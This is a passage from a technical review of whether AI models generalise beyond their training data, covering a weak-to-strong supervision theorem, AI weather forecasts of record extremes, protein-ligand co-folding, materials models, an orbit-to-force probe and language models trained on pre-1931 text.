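Lang and colleagues argue that a student does better than its supervisor when it cannot copy the supervisor's mistakes without making other mistakes as well. In their film-review experiment, the supervisor labelled only reviews containing "incredible" or "horrible". Because the labelled and unlabelled reviews do not overlap, the impossibility results for non-overlapping data apply, and any guarantee needs a further assumption. Lang and colleagues use an assumption about neighbouring examples.

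They choose a neighbourhood for every input. For text, this might be all its fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose representations lie within some distance r. For example, a negative review calls watching the film an "incredible burden", and the supervisor mistakenly labels it positive. The supervisor gives no label to a paraphrase without "incredible", but correctly labels a further paraphrase that includes "horrible". The unlabelled paraphrase therefore has both a wrongly labelled neighbour and a correctly labelled one.

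A student is robust at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same label as the input itself. Expansion describes how widely the neighbours of one set spread through another. A pair of sets (A, B) satisfies (c, q)-expansion if

$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

for every relevant subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B. Here $\mathcal N(U)$ is the set of all neighbours of members of U. If B is the unlabelled inputs, A the correctly labelled ones and c is 0.8, then any relevant tenth of the unlabelled inputs has neighbours among more than 8% of the correctly labelled ones.

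The theorem treats each true class separately, for example the reviews that really are negative. Within that class, let α be the error rate of the supervisor's labels (which must be below 1/2), d the share of labelled inputs on which student and supervisor disagree, and ρ the share of unlabelled inputs at which the student is not robust. There are three conditions. Sets of unlabelled inputs at which some possible student is robust but wrong must expand, with the same c and q, into the correctly labelled inputs. Sets at which some possible student is robust and right must expand into the wrongly labelled inputs. And the actual student must satisfy

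$$d + \rho < c\,(1 - q - \alpha)$$

Its error rate on the unlabelled inputs of the class is then at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\right)\rho + \max\left(q,\ \frac{d - c\,\alpha}{c\,(1 - 2\alpha)}\right)$$

The proof turns errors that nobody can see into disagreements that anybody can count. Suppose the student is robust and wrong on a share u of the unlabelled inputs. It repeats each wrong answer on the neighbours, whose correct answer is the same, so it is wrong there too. Where those neighbours have correct labels, it disagrees with them, and by expansion this happens on at least a share cu of the correctly labelled inputs. In the same way, the student repeats its right answers on neighbours with wrong labels and disagrees with those. Since it is robust on a share 1 − ρ of the unlabelled inputs, the two kinds of disagreement add up to

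$$d \ \ge\ c(1 - \alpha)\,u + c\,\alpha\,(1 - \rho - u)$$

The bound comes from solving for u and adding ρ, which allows for the student being wrong wherever it is not robust. The formula includes q because a set of mistakes smaller than q may not expand at all. The third condition rules out a student that is wrong on almost all unlabeled examples.

Suppose the supervisor's labels are wrong on 10% of inputs, the student disagrees with 15% of them, 2% of the unlabelled inputs are not robust, and q is 5%. The first part of the bound is 1.125 × 0.02 = 0.0225. For c = 0.8, the second part is (0.15 − 0.08)/0.64, or about 0.109, so the student is wrong on at most 13% of the unlabelled inputs. The guarantee weakens quickly as c falls:

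| Expansion c | Error on unlabelled inputs is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.31 | 50% |
| 0.21 | 79% |
| 0.2 or less | no bound |

At c = 0.21 the third condition only just holds, since 0.17 is less than 0.1785. At c = 0, when unlabelled inputs have no labelled neighbours, the theorem gives no bound on the error. A simpler theorem drops the assumption about wrongly labelled neighbours and assumes only that unlabelled inputs have correctly labelled ones. It still bounds the error at 23% for c = 0.8.

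The theorem also shows when a student cannot simply predict its supervisor's labels. With c = 0.8 and the other numbers as before, a student that meets the conditions must disagree with at least about 7% of the labels. A student that agrees with every label, including the mistakes, must give different answers to some neighbours, so it is not robust. A model that predicts people very well might do this. It could call the "incredible burden" review positive, because the supervisor would, and call its paraphrase negative. The theorem would then give no guarantee about the model's other answers.

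In practice, even a good model gives an odd answer to some paraphrase of almost any text. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a version of the result in which the student needs to give the same answer to a text and only most of its neighbours, provided that expansion does not depend on a few unusual neighbours.

### The theorem on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the assumptions on 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. The supervisor labelled only 6% of the reviews, based on two words. The student was a linear classifier that used representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text network. Language models produced the paraphrases used as neighbours.

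| Reviews without a label | Bound from the theorem | Highest error in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 37% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% |

Both bounds hold and both are better than guessing. A word-counting classifier trained on the same labels called every one of these reviews negative.

Among the reviews that had labels, the student improved on its supervisor only on the negative ones. The supervisor was wrong on 11% of these and the student on at most 4%. On positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. A companion theorem gave bounds of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, which correctly indicated where the student would improve.

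These bounds are encouraging but less secure than they look. Lang and colleagues left out the term for inputs on which the student is not robust. For the negative reviews, the measured expansion into correctly labelled reviews was only 0.16, so the theorem applies only if the student is robust on roughly 98% of them. Each percentage point of non-robust reviews would add about four points to the bound. The expansion figures are also estimates. Expansion is defined by the worst set of mistakes that any possible student could make, but finding that set exactly is computationally intractable, so the researchers looked only at students from five training runs.

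They also needed correct answers to check the assumptions, both to separate the supervisor's right labels from its wrong ones and to measure α. They even used a classifier trained on correct labels to discard paraphrases that seemed to have changed a review from negative to positive.

### When the supervisor is out of its depth too

In all these experiments, the supervisor labelled inputs of a kind it could handle to some extent. Its labels may get much worse on a new kind of task. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by having weak models label data from a different distribution than their training data. Ordinary weak-to-strong training then failed, and the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors.

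Lang and colleagues' bound suggests why this can happen. If the supervisor's error rate and the student's disagreement both rise to 40% while c stays at 0.8, the bound rises from 13% to 56%. The theorem no longer applies above an error rate of 50%, because most labels in the class are then wrong and a student that generalizes well from them will generalize their mistakes.

Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several weak models as supervisors and learning during training how much weight to give each. On tasks outside the training distribution, their method outperformed the alternatives by more than 30%, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. This works only if at least one supervisor is still fairly reliable, so it would not help with a question that every human gets wrong for the same reason.

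### Which new tasks could have labelled neighbours

Expansion requires that the new inputs have neighbours with labels, that those neighbours have the same correct answer, and that the student treats them alike. Nobody needs to have seen or answered the new inputs themselves. Some frontier tasks might meet these conditions. Suppose a company wants to know whether a million-line program contains a back door, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. Reviewers cannot tell, but they can label short programs. If the same kind of back door appears in short and long programs, and the network represents both by what the code does rather than by its length, then the long program has labelled neighbours.

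The best argument for optimism is that pretraining produces such representations. SentenceBERT's representations connected the 94% of film reviews without labels to the 6% with them. A language model trained on most of what people have written may have representations of "this argument has a gap" or "this code does something its author did not mention" that apply far beyond the cases people can judge. A few labels on easy cases would then be enough to select the right representation. On this view, the network already has the representations it needs to answer many questions that are new to humans.

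Representations can also make neighbours of statements that have different answers. The statements "x² − 1 = 0 has a real solution" and "x² + 1 = 0 has a real solution" differ by one sign and are about the same subject, but the first is true and the second false. If they are neighbours, a student that is robust at either statement gets one of them wrong. Smaller neighbourhoods can separate them, but then fewer new inputs have a labelled neighbour and c falls. Larger neighbourhoods raise c but make it harder for a student to be both robust and right. There was a size that worked for film reviews, but it is much less obvious that one exists for research mathematics, where the truth of a statement may depend on details that barely change its apparent subject.

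Some tasks fail for a simpler reason. The theorem works within one true class, so it needs labelled examples of that class, which these tasks may lack. If the question is whether a storm's winds will exceed every speed on record, no past storm has the answer yes. Judging whether a new AI system is scheming poses a similar problem unless developers have confirmed cases, perhaps ones they created on purpose, and real scheming looks like those cases to the model that judges it. If a program contains a back door of a kind that no reviewer has ever recognised, the labelled programs most similar to it would all be harmless-looking ones.

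Even if a task qualifies, somebody has to know that it does. The company can measure two of the quantities in the bound without correct answers, by counting how often the student disagrees with its labels and by paraphrasing the new questions to see whether the student's answers change. It cannot measure the supervisor's error rate or the expansion without correct answers. It could estimate both on older questions that people have since learned to check, but only by assuming that the new questions are like the old ones. Two tasks could both show 15% disagreement and 2% non-robust inputs, yet the student's error could be at most 13% on one and have no guaranteed limit on the other.

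## From 2023: tests in weather, biology, materials and physics

Calculating Lang and colleagues' bound requires some correct answers. In the natural sciences, these often become available later, when a storm arrives or a laboratory determines a protein's structure. Researchers can therefore test a model on cases unlike its training data and score its predictions afterwards. They can also withhold known cases from training, which avoids the wait and lets them control what the training data leaves out.

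### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, and repeat this step to forecast several days. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained one such model, FourCastNet, on data that excluded the strongest tropical cyclones.

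The researchers measured storm strength by air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm on a scale from 1 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data. A control dataset left out a random quarter instead but kept all the strong storms. They then tested models trained on each dataset on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, which they count as Category 5.

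The control version forecast these storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range it was trained on. Yet it was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, on weaker storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

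The training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures this low, but these storms did not help. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive them, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained further versions with strong storms removed from just one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions correctly forecast that every Category 5 storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. They were usually less accurate than the version trained on everything, but matched it on 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific. The result surprised the researchers because the input data implicitly encode location, so a network could have learned separate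 rules for each ocean.

The successful versions seem to have done better because they trained on examples of strong storms, not because they had learned more physics. Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecasts obeyed one relation that holds in real cyclones, a balance between the pressure gradient and the forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the forecasts violated it whether or not the model had trained on strong storms.

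The experiment is a harder test than forecasting a hurricane slightly stronger than Patricia, because it leaves a gap from about Category 2 to Category 5. It also used only one model, chosen partly because it takes little compute to train. But it suggests that a forecast of a record storm's strength may be too low, which is more dangerous than one that is too high when officials are deciding on an evacuation.

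### The rain in Dubai

In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours on the area around Dubai. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, consider whether the models extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The training data contained many such storms in the Northern Hemisphere.

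To find out, they fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data. They capped rainfall from storms of this type outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the Dubai records unchanged. The model's forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. The forecast should not have changed if the model had extrapolated from local storms.

This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because capping rainfall also teaches the model, falsely, that storms with this much moisture bring only 30 mm. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed the strong storms without replacing them with false data.

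GraphCast also did badly on some cases within the range of its training data. For five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although it had trained on a storm of the same type with 126 mm. The researchers attribute part of this to spectral bias, networks' tendency to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, which smooths out sharp peaks. A third model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Unfamiliarity can't explain the difference, because the storm was equally unfamiliar at both times.

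Sun and colleagues also speculate that the network may represent storms from distant regions similarly. Forecasting the Dubai storm would then be interpolation within the network's representations, even though the rainfall was far outside the local records. In the terms of Lang and colleagues' theorem, the storm would have labelled neighbours from other countries.

### Record heat and the choice of forecast

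A single storm is little evidence of how often a model fails. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each point on the map and each time separately. Most of the AI models they tested were more accurate than HRES, the leading physics-based model, across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

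The researchers see this as a failure to extrapolate, but Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute much of it to the way the models were compared. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' test give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose temperatures of 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely and the old record is 40. The best forecast by squared error is 39, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one physically possible outcome, so it may well forecast 42. Predicting the average could also explain why the errors grow with the margin by which a record is broken, since the most extreme outcomes are furthest above the average.

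Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European weather centre's physics-based model on forecasts of heat in 2022. They compared ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together express probabilities. Their main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen 21% better.

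| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |

The ranges cover lead times from half a day to five days. A simple correction for past errors brought the physics-based ensemble level with the AI models on this measure, which means that many of its misses came from a fixable bias. The AI models still had better Brier scores after the correction.

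The results also depend on which temperatures are treated as true. Wessel and colleagues used the starting states of the European centre's own forecasts, which contain 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models lost much of their advantage when measured against ERA5, and fell behind at some lead times, but they led again, by 7% to 19%, when measured against 5,778 weather stations.

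Wessel and colleagues conclude that any limits on AI models' ability to extrapolate did not make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. They do not conclude that the models can extrapolate. Both studies define records separately for each location, and Wessel and colleagues also separate them by hour of the day. A record January night in Paris may be ordinary in Madrid, so many of these cases probably resemble the rain in Dubai more than a storm unmatched anywhere.

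Tropical cyclones remain harder to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares the network behind WeatherNext 2 with the physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. The AI model forecast the storm's position better for about 90% of them but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. This may be partly because ERA5, which it was trained on, also underestimates cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of both position and strength were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. That average does not show how accurate it would be for a storm stronger than any in its database.

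### Where a molecule fits into a protein

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. The drug molecule is called a ligand, and its position and orientation in the pocket are its pose. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of the protein and the pose of the ligand together.

Researchers usually test co-folding models on structures that laboratories released after the model's training data ended. These structures can still resemble the training data, because laboratories often study close relatives of known proteins and ligands. The 2025 benchmark Runs N' Poses therefore scores each of its 2,600 later structures by its similarity to the training data. The score is high if some ligand in the training data had similar chemical features and shape and sat in the same pocket. According to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), results on the benchmark showed that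 the models largely memorise ligand poses.

Newer models still have this problem. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports results for the 90 ligands with the lowest similarity scores, all below 20 out of 100. Each model made 25 predictions per ligand, and only the one with the highest confidence counted.

| Model | Correct poses out of 90 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 26 |
| ESMFold2 | 25 |
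| Protenix | 19 |
| OpenDDE | 14 |

A method proposed in the same work raised the last three to 26, 23 and 22. These results are poor for a chemist who needs one reliable answer, but they are far above chance, since a ligand placed at random would almost never land in the right pose. At least some of the time, the models must be using something more general than memorized answers.

Public release dates can be misleading. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 cases, more than a fifth of the benchmark, because laboratories had deposited the structures by the comparison's cut-off date, the end of September 2021, even though the structures were released publicly later.

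Which kind of similarity to the training data matters depends on the question. *MIRAGE* (2026) examines predictions of how strongly a ligand binds, rather than where. Accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar from training, while similarity between the new ligand and known ones made no clear difference. In unfamiliar families, predictions were somewhat better for unfamiliar ligands than for familiar ones. A benchmark that sorted its cases only by ligand would have missed the main weakness, which was lower accuracy on unfamiliar protein families.

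### Leaving out a chemical element

In materials science, researchers can choose exactly which kinds of material to leave out of the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built more than 700 tests by removing all materials of one kind from the training data and testing models only on those. Some tests excluded every material containing a certain element, and others every material with a certain crystal symmetry. The models mostly predicted formation energy, a measure of how readily elements combine into a material. The correct answers came from quantum-mechanical calculations stored in three databases with up to a million entries.

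For 85% of the elements tested in one database, the best network's predictions had an R² above 0.95, even though its training data included no compounds of the element being tested. A much simpler method, which combines decision trees, reached that level for 68% of the elements. Leaving out a crystal symmetry instead of an element affected accuracy even less.

The models could do this because most of them describe an element by properties such as its row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so an unseen element's values can fall between those of familiar elements. A language model that received each element only as a word did worst on most of these tests.

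Li and colleagues then mapped the representations of the training and test materials. When they left magnesium out of the training data, 76% of its compounds still lay in regions that the training data covered well. When they left out oxygen, 87% of its compounds lay outside those regions. The predictions for these compounds were almost useless, with an R² near zero, but R² was above 0.9 for the remaining oxygen compounds.

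Li and colleagues conclude that most tests of this kind only measure interpolation. Earlier work had described large networks' success on materials with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability. But 92% of those materials lay within the training region on Li and colleagues' map, and Li and some of the same colleagues had already found that simple decision trees could predict them too. The map has only two dimensions, so it may distort which points are near each other, and its density predicts errors only on average. Even so, it separated easy cases from hard ones much better than the name of the missing element did.

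Leaving an element out of training hurt predictions most when the element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The main cause was chemical, because these elements bond in ways that a model cannot learn from other elements. More training data did not help, and sometimes it increased the error. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times as large, because the model fit more closely to patterns that hold for everything except hydrogen.

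The best network still put hydrogen compounds in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and true energies) and oxygen compounds in nearly the right order (0.9). It overestimated almost all of the energies, so a few known values might have been enough to correct the error.

All of these tests leave out a kind of material, but a search for better materials also has to go beyond the range of known values. Tasuku Sugiura and Teruyasu Mizoguchi at the University of Tokyo got an encouraging result on this with a method they call decoupled transfer learning, which Wanjek (2026) describes in *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory*. Most networks learn a representation and its relation to the property of interest at the same time. Sugiura and Mizoguchi instead took representations from three networks already trained on millions of atomic structures, left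 them unchanged, and trained a separate, simple model to predict formation energy from them.

They used only the alloys in a public database in 2018 and tested the model on those added over the next three years. For alloys with formation energies outside the 2018 range, the error was 68% lower than that of a widely used neural network. A simple model, like the linear fit to the planets' logarithms, can continue a trend steadily where a flexible one departs from it. This only works if the representation has turned the relation into a simple trend, and here the representation came from the earlier training. A stricter test would also exclude anything from after 2018 from the millions of structures used in that training. Mizoguchi says that the method still struggles with fundamentally different kinds of bonding and with elements that are rare in the training data, which is consistent with Li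 and colleagues' trouble with hydrogen.

### From orbits to forces

Kepler's laws describe how planets move but not the forces on them. Newton's laws explain the same orbits and can also be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has also learned Newton's mechanics.

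Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points.

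In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's predictions followed. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including

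$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

The first does not depend on distance. To check that the data were sufficient, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which predicted the force at a new point from the two most similar known points. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

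The comparison is a little unfair. The simple method was given the planet's mass, but the network could not have inferred it from the positions, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. But this does not explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where each one's motion carries information about the other, and again found a nonsensical law.

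A better defence of the network is that predicting orbits doesn't require forces. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, and a network could likewise continue an ellipse from its geometry. The training didn't reward it for also learning the forces. The researchers mention earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but that network had Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture.

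### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It needs a proposal for what matters about an input, which they call its state. In their simplest example, a counter moves along a row of five squares, and the input is the list of its moves. If it starts on square 1, the inputs "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on square 2, so they have the same state. The probe works as follows:

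1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and pick 100 inputs with their labels.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples and record its outputs for other inputs.
3. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels.
4. Compare the outputs for pairs of inputs.

Since the labels are random, the examples do not determine the label of a state that they leave out. But if the model's inductive bias follows the state, it will give "right" and "right, right, left" the same output every time, and it will often give different outputs to inputs that end on different squares. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the output for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) the state. The two scores are

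$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \ne \varphi(x')\big)$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. A model that always outputs 0 would be perfect on the first score and fail on the second.

They applied the probe to the row of squares and to the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. All the models had been trained to predict the next move.

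| Model and task | Top prediction is a legal move | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five squares | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, five squares | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. The Othello models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Knowing which moves are allowed is enough to predict a legal move, but not to count the pieces.

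The outputs for the orbits are numbers, so the probe measures how similar they are instead of whether they are equal. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities. It also often gave different outputs for orbits where these were nearly the same.

A model with a low score may still have learned something useful. On Othello, a transformer with no earlier training scored slightly higher than the trained one on R-IB and clearly higher on D-IB. Yet when both had to learn which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Across the five types of network tested, better probe scores tended to go with better results on such new tasks, though the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

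Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though Newton's law was certainly in all three models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

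### Telling the two kinds of novelty apart in advance

The successes mostly combined familiar parts in a new way. FourCastNet's training data included strong cyclones and the Western Pacific, but not strong cyclones in the Western Pacific, as with the hot public holiday. The clearest failures involved a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the data, a type of bonding that no other element showed, or a quantity that the training task never required. The distinction is not sharp, since the Tokyo method worked beyond the range of known energies and GraphCast fell short on rainfall well within the range of its data.

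The tests give mixed evidence on whether someone who has to act before the answer arrives can tell which kind of case they face. Li and colleagues' map needs no correct answers for the new materials, so a user could have used it to flag most oxygen compounds before anyone calculated their energies. For proteins, *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) compares the 25 poses a model generates for each of more than 2,000 protein-ligand combinations. In that test, agreement among the poses was a sign of accuracy, and anyone can measure it without knowing the true pose.

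Agreement among forecasts did not indicate accuracy for Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023 whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h within a day. Sun and colleagues ran the FourCastNet versions trained without strong cyclones from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Every forecast had the storm weakening at first, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that the storm was outside the range of the model's training data.

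## From 2024: whether language models can produce ideas absent from their data

Forecasting a storm's winds means finding an unknown value of a familiar quantity, but a new theory can require a new concept. In 2024 there was little sign that AI could supply one. Ord's remark that year about the lack of new results from foundation models (large models, such as language models, that developers adapt to many tasks) is now out of date, because AI systems settled many open mathematical problems in 2026. A proof answers a question that somebody has already stated, so the remaining dispute is the narrower one of whether AI can form a new concept, as Einstein did for general relativity, his theory of gravity.

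Current models are hard to test for the ability to produce new concepts, because their training data includes almost every concept that could serve as a test. Some researchers therefore train models only on old text and check whether they produce ideas that people had later. Others ask scientists to judge a model's suggestions for new research.

### Models trained on old text

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have since built such models, according to a *Nature* report summarised by 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?").

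The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein's starting point for general relativity was the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. He had the idea in 1907 and published it soon afterwards, so the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff might include it. The remaining work was largely a search for the right mathematics. A cutoff of 1900 is stricter because it predates the principle.

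Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, chose 1900 as the training data cutoff for his model Machina Mirabilis, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. His page for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes a small model with 3.29 billion parameters and extra training on old physics texts. Another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, went through reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. It received evidence about radioactive decay, the glow of hot objects and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and had to reason about why the old physics could not explain these phenomena.

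Most of the attempts failed, according to 张. In the best answer, on the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's light quanta of 1905, but the model did not develop the idea. More often it imitated the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the phenomena they described.

Even the answer about pulses is weaker evidence than it seems. Hla knew which experiments would overturn physics, but a physicist in 1900 faced many puzzles and could not know which ones mattered. A model that produces many answers will sometimes produce one that sounds right in hindsight. For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating elevator, which contains much of the idea the model was supposed to find.

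The best-documented model of this kind is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained this 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. To test how far ahead it could anticipate events, they measured how improbable it rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rated events after 1930 as more improbable than earlier ones. The increase was largest for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

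They also tested whether models trained on such old text, which contains nothing about digital computers, could learn to program. The prompt showed a few examples in Python, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text, though larger versions did slowly better. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. That may be right, but luck could also explain it, since the model had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character.

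### Knowledge from after the cutoff

A correct answer is weak evidence of generalization if the model could have read it in training. Levine and colleagues describe models trained only on old texts as free of this problem by construction, but their own account shows how hard it is to keep newer information out. A modern document can carry a wrong date, and an old book can have a new introduction or footnotes. The team filtered out texts containing anachronistic phrases, yet an earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The current version also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

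Hla had the same problem. According to the page for his cleaner model, the standard version was trained on 22 billion tokens that include some data from after 1900. The version he trained on contradictions seems to be based on the standard one.

Modern knowledge can also enter through the tools. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems that turn scanned pages into text sometimes insert modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes many mistakes. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on the older software's output reached 30% of the performance of a model trained on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. To make talkie follow instructions, the team used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers, and added conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After the grading stage, the smaller version had started to answer in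 numbered lists like those on modern websites.

Leaks make successes hard to credit, and failures are also hard to interpret when the model is weak. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The two were similar on basic language and arithmetic. So when talkie fails to anticipate an invention, the cause may be poor training text as much as any general limit of language models. A fair test would also check whether the modern twin fails as often on problems from beyond its own cutoff.

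Better models of this kind are possible, but old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far weaker than the systems that produced the proofs of 2026, and there is less text from before 1911 or 1900 than from before 1931. There may therefore be too little old text to answer Hassabis's question for current models.

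A model can also pass these tests only by reaching the result that scientists reached. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object to scoring research proposals by comparing them with later papers, because this rewards a model for recovering the path that research happened to take. A model with a 1900 cutoff that proposed a different workable theory of gravity would fail Hassabis's test, though this would be at least as remarkable as passing it.

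### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

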